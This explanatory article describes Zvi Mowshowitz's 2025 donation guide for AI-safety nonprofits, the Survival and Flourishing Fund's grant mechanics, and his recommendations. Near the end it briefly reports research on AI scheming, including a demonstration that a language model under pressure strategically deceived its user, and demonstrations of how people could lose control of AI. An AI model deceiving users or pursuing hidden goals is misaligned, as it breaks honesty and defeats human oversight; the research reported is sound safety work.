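# Zvi Mowshowitz's donation guide "The Big Nonprofits Post 2025"

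## The guide and the grant process behind it

*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* is a guide to charitable giving by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He published it in late November 2025 on his Substack newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, as the second edition of a list he first released in 2024. Most of the organisations in it work on the risks of advanced AI, mainly the risk that systems more capable than people escape human control and kill everyone. A minority instead screen orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, plan how to feed people after a nuclear war, or try to build a new city in Africa.

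The guide has 83 entries, including two for Mowshowitz's own projects and two for one organisation that both runs programmes and advises donors. Readers can search and sort the list on a companion website, and a podcast reading of the guide lasts two hours. Mowshowitz's writing also appears on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many people in AI safety read.

Mowshowitz wrote the guide for people who already want to donate and are looking for places to give. For readers who have little to give and don't want to do research, he bolded the organizations in the table of contents that he is most confident are good choices for a small donation. Other readers may soon have much more to give, because he expects OpenAI and Anthropic employees to be able to sell their shares.

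Anonymous donors support Mowshowitz, without conditions, so that he can write the newsletter full time. He also runs Balsa Research, a small policy group that wants Congress to repeal the Jones Act, a law restricting shipping between American ports, and he sits on the board of CFAR, which teaches reasoning skills in workshops. His knowledge of the organisations in the guide comes largely from evaluating grant applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2021, 2024 and 2025. The guide draws on his findings from the last two of those rounds and adds some organisations that applied to neither.

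SFF organises grant recommendations, chiefly for money given by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn created it largely so that he would not make the donation decisions himself. A well-known large donor has trouble holding an ordinary conversation, because anyone he meets may be trying to get a grant. If other people choose the grants, he can truthfully say that there is no point in pitching to him.

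### How a round works

Tallinn begins by picking the recommenders, who evaluate the applicants. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, published in December 2021, Mowshowitz wrote that for his first round, that year, Tallinn approached a set of candidates and narrowed them down with a few rules of thumb (a spread of views, a mix of experienced people and newcomers) and some randomness. The 2024 and 2025 rounds each had twelve recommenders, with six on a Main Track, three on a Fairness Track and three on a Freedom Track. Mowshowitz sat on the Freedom Track both times.

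Organisations then apply, and their applications go first to a separate group of people who hold small budgets for quick early grants, which SFF calls speculation grants. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined this group when the programme was new, and in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) he told readers that Tallinn had given him $200,000 to distribute as he saw fit. The money goes out at once, because applicants often cannot wait for the main round. Mowshowitz (2024) explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that the grants also affected the main round. Applications that attracted at least $10,000 in speculation grants went through to the recommenders, who could ignore the rest. The early granters have a reason to choose well, because if the recommenders later rate a grant highly, the person who made it gets the money back to grant again,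 sometimes with more added.

A speculation grant counts towards whatever the main round awards. In 2025 the recommenders settled on $750,000 for the forecasting site Metaculus, which already had a $65,000 speculation grant, so it was due another $685,000. If the speculation grant is larger than the final recommendation, the organisation keeps it and gets nothing more. ALLFED, which works on food after a nuclear war, had $40,000 in speculation grants and a final recommendation of $30,000.

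The next step is the core of the method, which SFF calls the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". For every applicant, each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do, given how many dollars the applicant has already received. These estimates form a curve that normally slopes downwards, since an organisation spends its first money on what matters most. In 2021 a recommender could set only the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars that would be of any use, and how much the line between those points should bend. With the default straight line, if the first dollar is worth v and the organisation can use L dollars, the next dollar after x dollars is worth v × (1 − x/L).

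That default rewarded large requests. If an applicant that has received $90,000 can use only $100,000, its next dollar counts for a tenth as much as its first. If it has persuaded the recommender that it could use $1 million, the next dollar still counts for 91% as much as the first, so the applicant keeps receiving money. Mowshowitz pointed this out in 2021 and put "ask for lots of money" second on a list of ten tips for applicants, just after applying at all. By 2024 recommenders could build the curve from several straight pieces, which let them give the first $100,000 very high priority and anything beyond it little or none. The old settings had made this hard.

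The recommenders do this work before and between meetings. In 2024 they held three or four meetings of three hours each. In 2021 the software flagged the applicants the recommenders disagreed about most, and the group voted on which to discuss. Anyone with a conflict of interest could answer questions about an applicant but not fund it. Mowshowitz had to sit out the decision on Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and he believes his absence cost it a decent amount of money.

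Once the curves are final and the funders have decided how much money each recommender directs, the software pays it out in turns. On each turn, it gives $1,000 of one recommender's money to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves, taking into account what everyone has given so far. This repeats until no recommender has money left.

Suppose, for example, that Recommender 1 has $200,000 to direct and Recommender 2 has $100,000. Both rank organisation X first until it has $100,000 in total. After that, Recommender 1 prefers Y and Recommender 2 prefers Z. Both think W is quite good and place it third. Over the first fifty rounds, each gives X $50,000, which brings it to $100,000. Recommender 1 then gives the remaining $150,000 to Y, and Recommender 2 gives the remaining $50,000 to Z. W gets nothing, although it had two supporters and Y had one.

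An applicant therefore does better with one strong champion than with mild approval from everybody. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the process is designed to favour whatever at least one recommender is excited to fund, and the resulting list does not represent the group's average opinion. In 2025, SFF recommended $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned the decision.

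The one partial counterweight is a simulated participant called the Synthetic Mean Recommender. It has a budget like the others, and its curves are an equally weighted average of everyone's. This gives broadly liked applicants some chance, and a recommender's view of an organisation can matter even if that recommender would never have funded it. But it directed only about $3.6 million of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in 2025.

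The example also shows how much power the funder keeps. If the two budgets were swapped and every opinion stayed the same, Y would get $50,000 and Z would get $150,000. In 2021 the recommender with the most money directed about twice as much as the one with the least. Tallinn delegates the judging of applicants, but he chooses the judges and decides how far to trust each of them. In 2025 he could also make final adjustments to the amounts, and SFF's rules allow him to make grants that the process did not endorse.

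### Matching pledges

In 2025, SFF also began letting applicants take some or all of their money as a matching pledge, which SFF pays only as other donors give. Each applicant chose its own deadline and a matching rate from 0.25x to 4x. In SFF's example, an organisation with a $100,000 pledge at 2x receives two dollars from SFF for each dollar from other donors, so it must raise $50,000 to collect the full amount. Lower rates require more outside money. Lightcone took a $500,000 pledge at 0.25x and would have to raise $2 million to collect all of it.

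Applicants accepted the extra risk because the software gave them a boost for it, counting the outside money as part of what the grant would achieve. SFF wanted organisations to depend on it less and other donors to give more. The matching complicated the recommenders' calculations. Mowshowitz writes that he gave the Effective Institutions Project, which works on AI governance, less than he would have liked in hindsight, because of quirks in the matching and his attempts to correct his curves for them.

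One of the largest pledges went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international agreement to halt AI progress. The pledge was $1,392,000 at 1x, with a deadline at the end of December 2025. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI reported $1.8 million from small donors that December and $1.6 million in SFF matching. The matching figure is larger than the pledge, probably because it includes MIRI's $215,000 speculation grant. The pledge and the grant add up to about $1.6 million, and SFF made some speculation grants conditional on matching that year.

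### What one recommender could check

The grant process depends on the recommenders' estimates, and Mowshowitz bluntly describes how he made his in 2024. He had well over 100 applications to assess, and about $1 million depended on his decisions alone. He compares the job to blitz chess. For most applicants, he read the application once, looked at a few of the linked documents, judged that the organisation was unlikely to meet his standard, and entered the best numbers he could. For some, he also emailed people who might know them or had a phone call, usually of 30 to 60 minutes. He used Anthropic's model Claude but found its help limited. The job was no easier the next year. He worked well over the required hours in both rounds, and says he still could not seriously investigate every promising applicant.

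With so little time, he relied on signals that are hard to fake. He felt surest when someone he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it, or when he could verify a big accomplishment himself. He asks whether this gives insiders an advantage over outsiders and answers "Oh, hell yes." He tried to correct for this but doubts he did enough. The guide draws on the same knowledge, so a confident entry may reflect the quality of a project's work, but it may also reflect how close its people are to Mowshowitz and his friends, and a donor cannot easily tell which.

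The Freedom Track narrowed Mowshowitz's view further. SFF had created it out of worry that the usual process gave too little weight to freedom, especially where AI affects it. The track cut its three members off from the other nine, so he could compare notes with only two people and had a hard time dividing up the work. He was also unsure what promoting freedom meant here, since a light rule now might prevent a heavy one later, and people have to survive to be free. When he asked how much to emphasise freedom, he was told to give it some emphasis, but not to the exclusion of everything else. He moved the few explicitly freedom-focused applicants up his ranking and otherwise backed what he thought best.

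His SFF numbers reflected more than his view of each organisation's quality. He cut his estimates for programmes that recruit and train people, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour them. He also held back from organisations that could raise money elsewhere. He thinks METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, does great work, but its quality was already well known and its budget was outgrowing SFF's. He preferred to give such groups a small sum as an endorsement and save the rest for applicants whose merits were harder for outside funders to see.

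### From too much money to too little

Mowshowitz thought the 2021 round, which allocated $9.6 million, arguably had the opposite problem, which he called "Too Much Money". He wrote that any one recommender in control of the full sum would have handed back a substantial part of it for lack of worthwhile places to put it. The software listed a virtual applicant named "hold", which meant keeping the money until a later round. With so much money available, an organisation only needed to convince somebody that funding it was better than doing nothing. The recommenders mostly filtered out bad bets, and a familiar story and the right connections helped an applicant get through.

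Much of the money went to organisations with ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. SFF has no formal link to the movement, and Mowshowitz does not consider himself a member. Yet a majority of the 2021 money went to applicants with the movement's branding in their titles, which he took as a sign of how much reputation and acquaintance influenced the outcome.

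Three years later there were more than twice as many applications, and Mowshowitz found them consistently better. Part of the improvement came from the speculation grants, which had not existed in his first round and now kept weak applications out. Many applicants also asked for far more than they had ever spent and told a tidy story that linked them to credible people. He recognised his own advice from 2021 in these applications, and went through the requests again to mark down the inflated ones. Even so, he could not fund every organisation in his top category, which he calls "shut up and take my money". He also no longer favoured waiting to give money, because he now thought that AI more capable than people could arrive soon and that governments would settle much of their approach to it before long.

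The 2025 round brought even more good applications, many from organisations growing beyond what SFF could support. SFF lets recommenders publish their own evaluations if they respect applicants' privacy and the anonymity of colleagues who want it. Over two rounds, Mowshowitz had collected opinions on groups that could use more money than he had to direct, and he wrote the guide to share those opinions with other donors.

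## How the guide tells donors to choose, and what its ratings mean

Before listing any organisations, Mowshowitz explains how to choose one. He first tells readers not to let him or anyone else decide for them what matters, which kinds of action work, or which strategies are most promising. The reason is clearest in policy, where two donors who both worry about AI may disagree about whether a certain law would help. If a group lobbies for that law, the donor who opposes it should want the group to fail, and the better the group is at lobbying, the worse a gift to it looks to that donor. So he tells donors to refuse any organisation that pushes for what they consider bad policy or works in a way they consider useless, even if he likes it.

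Mowshowitz also states his own leanings, so donors who disagree with them can reorder the list. He looks mainly for work that helps stop AI from killing everyone. He sees the most value in groups that influence the policies of governments and AI companies, but he still values unfashionable technical research. As in the SFF rounds, he gives low priority to programmes that train people.

*A Donor's Biggest Decision* (2026), an essay by an anonymous donor whose gifts have ranged from tiny sums to millions of dollars, argues that the choice is less personal than Mowshowitz suggests, because a good opportunity is mostly good whoever funds it. On this view, donors who treat giving as a matter of taste, like decorating a house, serve themselves at the expense of the beneficiaries. I think the two positions are closer than they sound, since Mowshowitz wants donors to act on their beliefs about what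 works, and those beliefs can be wrong.

### Local knowledge

Mowshowitz believes the best places to give are the ones a donor knows first-hand. His main argument is about adverse selection, which occurs when the goods still on sale are those that better-informed buyers turned down. Many funders will look at an organisation whose work is easy for outsiders to understand and check, and if it is excellent, one of them has probably funded it already. If it still lacks money, it is more likely that other funders turned it down. A donor who knows somebody doing good work that funders have never heard of avoids this problem, because the donor knows why the work lacks funding.

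By this argument, a reader's best option may well not be in the guide. Many of the organisations in it had already applied to SFF. Mowshowitz accepts this, and tells readers who know of better organisations to fund them without his approval, especially obscure ones.

The anonymous donor draws the opposite lesson from the same problem, warning that an obscure project may reach an amateur donor because more sophisticated donors have already found its flaws. Donors can also easily find objective-sounding reasons why a friend's charity is great. Obscurity is therefore a good sign only if a donor really knows why others have not given.

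That can be hard to establish. In January 2024 the organisers of AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which newcomers join a research project, warned that it would close without new money. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024) reported that a former participant had just donated €5,000. The donor's project from the camp was continuing at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, where four of the six people on the donor's team had attended a camp.

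This was local knowledge of the kind Mowshowitz recommends. But another commenter, Thomas Kwa, thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had declined for a good reason. Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for a grantmaker, had found the people leading its projects much weaker than in earlier years. The donor knew the camp as it was two years earlier and had only glanced at the current projects.

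### Whom to pay, and how much to check

For donors who know someone who should clearly be left alone to do what they think best, Mowshowitz recommends giving that person money without conditions, and enough that they needn't worry about reasonable expenses. Applying for grants takes time, but he is more concerned about how it changes the work. People who must regularly justify themselves drift towards whatever is easy to justify, and he thinks a version of this is badly damaging academic science. His evidence is largely his own newsletter, whose donors do not try to steer him. This is a single success described by the recipient, so it doesn't show how often such grants are wasted.

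Mowshowitz also wants donors to reward work already done. If people come to expect such gifts, they have a reason to do valuable work before anyone has agreed to pay for it. So he would give someone with an exceptional record more than their next project alone justifies. He also objects to making people prove their cost-effectiveness again every year.

Mowshowitz advises donors to do more research when a gift is a larger share of their money. For small gifts, his bigger worry is that people will check more than is worthwhile, or give up and donate nothing. The anonymous donor, who favours rigour almost everywhere else, agrees, having watched young donors agonise over how to split $500 among twenty recipients. Mowshowitz suggests that donors, particularly employees of AI companies, save effort by comparing notes with people they trust.

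### Thinking beyond the next dollar

The guide's most contentious advice is about marginal value, the good done by the next dollar. SFF's recommenders estimate it for every applicant, and the EA Forum's *thinking at the margin* calls such reasoning critical for judging a decision. Mowshowitz thinks donors create bad incentives when they consider only marginal value, though he doesn't object to considering it.

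Suppose a group has a vital project that costs $400,000 and a minor one that costs $100,000. It has raised $400,000, so it is $100,000 short. Say the vital project is worth 100 units of good, the minor one is worth 5, and a partly funded project is worth nothing. If the group pays for the vital project first, it achieves 100 units without further donations, and another $100,000 adds 5.

Suppose instead that the group pays for the minor project first, which leaves $300,000 for the vital one, which is not enough. It achieves 5 units without the donation and 105 with it, so the same $100,000 adds 100. With the donation, the group does the same work under either plan, but a donor who looks only at what the next dollar adds will find the second plan twenty times as attractive. Such donors favor groups that put their best work at risk over groups that protect it.

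GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, argues that an outstanding core programme is not enough reason to give, because a donor still has to ask what the charity will do differently with more money. For example, it argued that the surgery charity Smile Train was short of skilled surgeons rather than funds. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, it concluded that the relief effort as a whole had no room for more funding, since the Japanese government could afford the best response possible.

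GiveWell's method also weakens the invented case. GiveWell asks how a charity's activities would change at different levels of total funding, and later compares the answers with what happened. If a donor asked the second group what it would do without the extra $100,000, its managers would presumably say that they would drop the minor project and finish the vital one. The donation would then add only 5 units, as it does for the careful group, and the danger to the vital project would have been a bluff. But if the group has already spent the money on the minor project, the vital one really will fail without the donation, and a donor who refuses to help gives up 100 units now to discourage the same behaviour later.

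The argument is strongest against donors who take a budget at face value. It doesn't refute careful marginal reasoning, but that reasoning takes a lot of work. GiveWell analyses funding needs in this depth only for charities it considers highly promising, because the analysis takes up a lot of time for both GiveWell and the charity. Few people choosing from a list of 83 entries will do this much analysis.

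Judging each dollar separately is also difficult because what a dollar achieves depends partly on what other money the group expects. According to *returns functions and funding gaps*, a post on the EA Forum, a group that receives small unexpected gifts will probably spend them on its least cost-effective activity, while one that expects a large total can take more risks. Mowshowitz likewise tells donors not to be too afraid of modest overfunding, since it relieves the pressure to raise more.

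In 2025 Mowshowitz added a warning to the advice from the first edition, *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), about donors who give only if a project would otherwise be in trouble. He says they are "defecting", a game theory term for taking advantage of other people's cooperation.

GiveWell also tries to avoid this, even though it reasons about marginal donations. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Whoever learns of the other's plan has a reason to give nothing, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell proposes that they be honest and each give half.

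GiveWell tried something similar that year with a real donor, who planned to give $1 million to a charity called SCI. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million in total, but the donor wanted it to have more. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its target, SCI would have ended up with about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have received about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway, at $6.8 million, so that the donor would not regret having spoken up.

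Some advisers' clients don't need to compare charities. In *Stop asking “how good is this” to decide between donation opportunities*, Zach, a donation adviser, explains that the team keeps recommending money for an opportunity until its next dollar is worth no more than a dollar elsewhere. It then doesn't matter which of the team's recommendations a donor picks, apart from special cases such as legal caps on political donations. Readers of the guide can't assume the same about its entries, because nobody directs their money to even out the differences between them.

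### What the ratings measure

Mowshowitz gives each organisation a confidence level of high, medium or low rather than a precise rank. High means he has enough information to be confident that the organisation is at least a good pick. Medium and low mean that he is less sure and that the donor should consider doing more research. He says that even low is high praise, because most organisations would not come close to making the list. He rates 38 entries high, 18 medium and 27 low.

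The ratings reflect whether Mowshowitz thinks a donation is a sensible bet, not whether he expects the project to succeed. He gives a high rating to the Bramble Center, which runs workshops on practical courage, because he is confident that the donation is worth the risk, though he is far from confident that the project will work. A low rating may mean that he has doubts or just that he had no time to look. Readers have to check the entry to find out which, and even that does not always settle it. For Existential Risk Observatory, a small group that researches how to pause AI, he writes that he has lowered his confidence to low, but the entry is labeled medium.

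"Funding needed" is a separate scale:

| Label | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than about $250,000 could probably fund it fully | 16 |
| Medium | Between about $250,000 and $2 million could plausibly fund it fully | 31 |
| High | It could probably make good use of more than about $2 million | 32 |

Three more entries currently need no funding, and one has no label. Mowshowitz kept the 2024 thresholds, although many organisations had grown and more of them now fall under "high". He uses "high" only when he is confident that a group can absorb more money after SFF's grants.

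A reader objected in the comments that the name of this scale is misleading. A tiny organisation that will soon close unless it gets donations is labelled "low" if its whole budget is under $250,000. Someone skimming the guide may conclude that the organisation doesn't need the money and miss a chance to make a real difference.

AI Safety Camp shows that an organisation can be desperate for money even though its need counts as "low" on Mowshowitz's scale. When Remmelt and Linsefors warned of closure, five donors had offered $7,000 through the funding site Manifund, but the camp would lose that money unless it raised another $21,000. The full $28,000 might have paid for a minimal version the next year. Mowshowitz did label the camp's need "low" in 2025, but by then it was better off. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* lists a 2025 SFF grant of $90,000 plus a matching pledge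 of $110,000. The label would have fitted in both years, so donors can't judge from it how urgent the need is. GiveWell's phrase "room for more funding" would have been a clearer name.

### What the ratings leave out

The list contains only positive entries. Mowshowitz silently leaves out organisations that he considers a poor use of further money, or that he expects his full opinion would harm more than help. He also leaves out groups he does not know well enough and several that asked to be omitted, so a donor can't treat a missing name as a warning. He offers to remove any organisation that dislikes what he wrote, which makes the more critical entries less likely to stay up.

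Mowshowitz tells large donors to assume that he gave an organisation less attention than it deserves, unless he already knew it from elsewhere. Some of his checks date from 2024, and he is somewhat less confident in those if he has heard nothing since. He also warns that the funding labels may be out of date when donors read them, so large donors should ask the organisation first.

Mowshowitz declares several conflicts of interest besides those with Balsa Research and CFAR. He lists his own newsletter as a place to give, but tells readers that he is financially fine and they should feel no pressure. He has known everyone involved in Lightcone for a long time, and CFAR used to be its umbrella organisation. The Good Ancestor Foundation, which prepares for disasters such as nuclear war and internet outages, helps to handle the funding for his writing, and he cites this help as a sign that the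 foundation makes good decisions. He also chooses grants for Manifund.

Of these six, all but Manifund have a high confidence rating, compared with fewer than half of all entries. This need not be favouritism, because the scale partly measures how much Mowshowitz knows, and he knows most about the people he works with. But to a donor without those ties, a "high" rating means less in these entries than in one where he had nothing at stake.

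### Letting someone else choose

A donor who does not want to pick organisations can give to a regranter, a fund or person that passes donations on to projects it selects. Mowshowitz funded no regranters in his recent SFF rounds because he already had more excellent applicants than money and saw no reason to have someone else find more. He considers regranters reasonable for donors with little time, since they save effort, can make small, well-targeted grants, and spare the donor from other people's pitches. But he worries about donors leaving too much to large institutions, including those of effective altruism.

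The anonymous donor goes much further and thinks most donors should delegate most of their giving. The donor argues that full-time grantmakers should do better than hobbyists, just as specialists do at surgery and car repair, and that people don't notice the difference because bad giving rarely hurts the giver. The weak point of this argument is that donors still have to choose a grantmaker. The donor admits that this choice is harder in AI safety than in global health, because there are fewer regranters, they disagree more, and their track records are harder to assess.

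For large sums, Mowshowitz's first choice is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which he rates with high confidence. SFF takes no ordinary donations, but a person or institution with at least $250,000 can join a round as a funder. The applicants and recommenders are already doing the work, and he thinks more money would motivate recommenders to spend more time on it. He is praising a process he has taken part in three times. The process has changed since he wrote. According to SFF's *sff 2026 s process grant round application announcement*, all three tracks of the main round now evaluate every guaranteed eligible application, and there are also themed rounds.

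SFF is a poor fit for small donors and small grants. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a spinoff of the Long-Term Future Fund, usually makes grants in the low six figures. Mowshowitz has high confidence in the fund. Other SFF recommenders thought highly of its leader's ability to judge projects, and private conversations about its plans made Mowshowitz more enthusiastic.

Mowshowitz has medium confidence in Manifund, which divides money among regranters who each choose independently. Donors can also entrust money to him there, though he warns that he is short of time and would mostly rely on what he already knows. Linch (2024), a competitor, points out two drawbacks for applicants in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*: no funder is obliged to look at any particular project on Manifund, and applicants can't share private information because everything is public.

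Linch works on the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which gives four- to six-figure grants, mostly to individuals and mostly for work on the risks of AI. Mowshowitz has low confidence in the fund. He thinks a decent share of its listed grants are good, but he does not know whether its process is fair, favours insiders, or pushes people towards standard projects. He also wonders whether its marginal grants are much less effective than its average ones, so he does consider what an additional dollar would achieve when the recipient is a fund.

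Linch argues that something like the fund has to exist. Most major funders have minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and many avoid controversial work. AI companies also fund much of the technical safety research, which may discourage criticism of them. At typical stipends, $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's work. This is a good argument for having such a fund, but Linch acknowledges that a complete case for donating would also have to examine the marginal grants and their cost-effectiveness. The argument also does little to settle Mowshowitz's doubts about fairness, and Linch concedes that being a grantee is often a poor experience.

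Advisers leave the final decision with the donor. Longview Philanthropy advises people who give more than $1 million a year and runs funds that others can donate to. Mowshowitz saw some good choices in its portfolio and would find its analysis useful, but he fears that it favours organisations that are well known and easy for outsiders to assess. He has low confidence in Longview and would not rely on it alone.

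The guide rates the Effective Institutions Project highly, both as an adviser and for its own projects. Mowshowitz has not reviewed its advice to donors and bases the adviser rating on its other work. The project has access to many of the applicants he saw. SFF agreed to share applications with it, and according to Granted AI, a grant listing site, the project expected to recommend $5 million to $15 million for SFF applicants in 2025.

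## The AI safety and policy organisations it recommends

Mowshowitz's top choice in the whole guide is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, the Lighthaven conference campus in Berkeley, and the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. Lightcone does not directly do policy work or unconventional technical research, the two areas he puts first. But he thinks that improving the places where people who work on AI risk publish and meet helps many projects at once.

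Lightcone costs about $3 million a year to run, and Lighthaven earns part of that back in fees. Mowshowitz thinks losing LessWrong, the forum or the campus would be a serious and avoidable mistake. He believes Lightcone could make excellent use of more than ten times what it now spends. It could pay off the mortgage on the campus, buy neighbouring buildings before hostile neighbours cause trouble, and later open more sites.

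The case for giving Lightcone the first $3 million is much better than the case for giving it the next $30 million. If closure would be a great loss, a donor has good reason to prevent it, but we can infer little from that about what a second campus would achieve. Lightcone's staff note that expansion would need the right people as well as money.

Donors know why Lightcone is short of money. Mowshowitz explained in 2024 that a lawsuit from the collapsed crypto exchange FTX had made fundraising very difficult until the two sides reached a costly settlement. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, also would not support Lightcone, even though its own evaluators found it highly effective. This partly answers his worry about adverse selection, since these funders stayed away for reasons other than the quality of the work.

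In *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), Lightcone Infrastructure asked for $2 million for the following year, and donors had given $1,457,155 through that page by June 2026. Lightcone has since built a platform that lets large donors use its evaluators and split the cost of a grant with others without committing money in advance. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the platform's first round of grants has already been decided.

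### Influencing governments

In policy, Mowshowitz backs people who have already built connections and gotten results, because he finds it very hard to tell what works. He thinks most think tanks are largely a waste of money, even for donors who believe in their cause, but that a small group that knows whom to approach can achieve a lot.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised a statement, signed by many leading researchers and heads of AI companies, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also helped get SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, to the governor, who vetoed it. Mowshowitz likes that CAIS takes big risks and is not afraid of looking foolish. American law limits how much an ordinary charity can spend on politics, so CAIS has a separate Action Fund for political work. He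 favours giving to the Action Fund first when tax makes no difference to the donor.

His support for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is harder to reconcile with his other views. FAI tries to influence AI policy from the political right. Its main cause is innovation, which others often use as an argument against regulating AI at all, and Mowshowitz thinks those people are deeply wrong. He has also disagreed strongly with both of FAI's AI specialists, Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball. Ball was perhaps the most important opponent of SB 1047 and worked in the White House before joining FAI.

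Mowshowitz nevertheless rates FAI highly, mainly because it can speak to Republicans in terms familiar to them, which few groups worried about AI can do. He finds it especially strong on compute governance, the control of the chips that AI needs. Hammond also came out against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, at some risk to his standing with allies on the right.

A donor who supported SB 1047 and follows Mowshowitz's rule against funding bad policy may object to helping pay one of the bill's leading opponents. He replies that there are no good alternatives, because anyone who wants to stay in that coalition has to compromise. Donors who care only about AI should also make sure that FAI spends their money on AI work, since much of its agenda is unrelated.

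The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) writes papers for officials and meets with them. It is the only other solid way to reach Republicans that Mowshowitz knows of, and it too is strong on chips. Readers can check part of this judgement because its leader, Peter Wildeford, publishes his analysis online. Mowshowitz would especially like IAPS to have money from outside the field's usual funders, so that it is independent of Open Philanthropy.

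He is more enthusiastic about the Secure AI Project, which wants AI companies to have public safety and security protocols. He applied a stricter standard to new organisations in 2025 but still added this one with a high rating. He has worked with its staff and praises their care and results, but he does not name any of the results, so readers have to trust his experience.

Encode began as a group of young volunteers, helped with SB 1047, and now wants to turn professional. Mowshowitz thinks it has earned the money. He worries that youth organisations tend to drift towards left-wing causes, and that Encode may end up working mostly on AI ethics rather than catastrophic risk. He welcomes its origins outside the usual AI safety circles, but thinks they make the drift more likely.

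In Europe he favours The Future Society. Sources he trusts credit it with helping to get the EU's AI Act to cover the most capable general-purpose models. It also helped improve the Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can comply with the Act. He does not think the Act is a good law, but believes that without such work it could have hurt AI development while doing almost nothing for safety.

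### Evidence that readers cannot check

Some of these ratings depend on information Mowshowitz will not publish. He writes that CAIS has improved policy in non-public ways, only some of which he knows about, and that the policy world would be a lot worse without it. He has "private reasons" to believe FAI is effective.

Mowshowitz also rates the Effective Institutions Project highly, and this is the recommendation that relies most on his word. The organisation's own projects deal with the danger that AI concentrates power in a few hands, or that power passes from people to AI without anyone intending it. Mowshowitz says he has confirmed from private information that it has had big wins, including better safety practices at a major AI company. The organisation asked him to keep the details confidential, so he does not say which company it was, what changed, or how he knows that the organisation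 deserves the credit. For the work the organisation can discuss, he points to a public write-up by Founders Pledge, which advises donors.

The evidence may also be old. Mowshowitz described the win at the AI company in almost the same words in 2024, and had already cited private reasons for backing FAI. He does not say whether he has since learned anything new about either. But the remarks about secret achievements at CAIS first appear in 2025.

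Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a company or official who quietly takes advice may stop listening if the adviser boasts about it in a fundraising appeal. But an organisation can choose which successes to show an evaluator, and outsiders can't correct him if he gives it too much credit. Without the private evidence, the case for CAIS is still good, because its statement and its work on SB 1047 are public. The case for FAI becomes weaker, and little remains of the case for the Effective Institutions Project beyond the public write-up.

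### Informing the public and officials

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute is best known for polling Americans about AI. Mowshowitz used to worry that its questions were slanted, but considers the recent ones about as neutral as an advocacy group's questions can be. For one poll on SB 1047, the institute worked with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. Critics say the polls mostly show that people vaguely dislike AI and favour regulation, and that they hold these opinions weakly. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks somebody still has to do the polling, because others claim the public holds the opposite views.

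Palisade Research shows decision makers what current AI systems can do and how people could lose control of them. Mowshowitz has found that people in national security respond best to concrete examples. He has watched several of Palisade's demonstrations, and his impression is that they mattered. CivAI also gives demonstrations, but about nearer-term threats. He presumes that these help too, though he worries that they could draw attention to the wrong dangers. He gives CivAI a medium rating.

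The AI Futures Project was the application Mowshowitz most wanted to fund in the 2024 round, excluding those where he had a conflict of interest. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and apparently given up most of his wealth to keep his right to criticise the company. Mowshowitz thought this alone deserved a reward. A reader of the 2024 edition was less impressed, and asked what any former OpenAI employee had revealed, besides the restrictions themselves, in the six months since the company lifted them.

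The project published its main work, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It is a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake people within a few years. It revealed no secrets, but the US vice president read it, and Mowshowitz believes it greatly improved the public debate. The project now has enough money for the medium term, so it doesn't urgently need donations.

### Halting AI

Mowshowitz recommends MIRI only to donors who share its outlook. MIRI's leaders campaign for an international halt to advanced AI development because they think researchers are very unlikely to learn to make it safe in time. He disagrees with parts of their approach but strongly believes they should have the money to fight for a better future as they see fit. He considers their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at least a modest success on its own terms.

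Mowshowitz had been blunter in 2024, when he wrote that an outright pause was nowhere near the best policy at that point. He still listed the protest group PauseAI, because he thought people who want a pause should say so openly. The high rating for MIRI is likewise a judgement about its staff and their record, not an argument for halting AI.

### Technical research

Mowshowitz looked less closely at mainstream technical research in 2024, partly because other funders could easily judge it. He thinks employees of AI companies are especially well placed to choose among the groups doing this research, since they have the technical knowledge and the contacts.

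Mowshowitz calls METR the gold standard for outside tests of dangerous abilities in AI models. Ideally the companies that build the models would cover the full cost, but they do not. He recommends METR above all to large donors who need to justify their choice to others, because its work is easy to explain.

The Alignment Research Center, which METR split off from, does theoretical work on making AI safe. Mowshowitz considers it a safe choice for donors who want to fund such research and have no particular person in mind. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Apollo's researchers showed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit that a language model under pressure can strategically deceive its user. Mowshowitz expects more results like this to serve as warnings that get people's attention.

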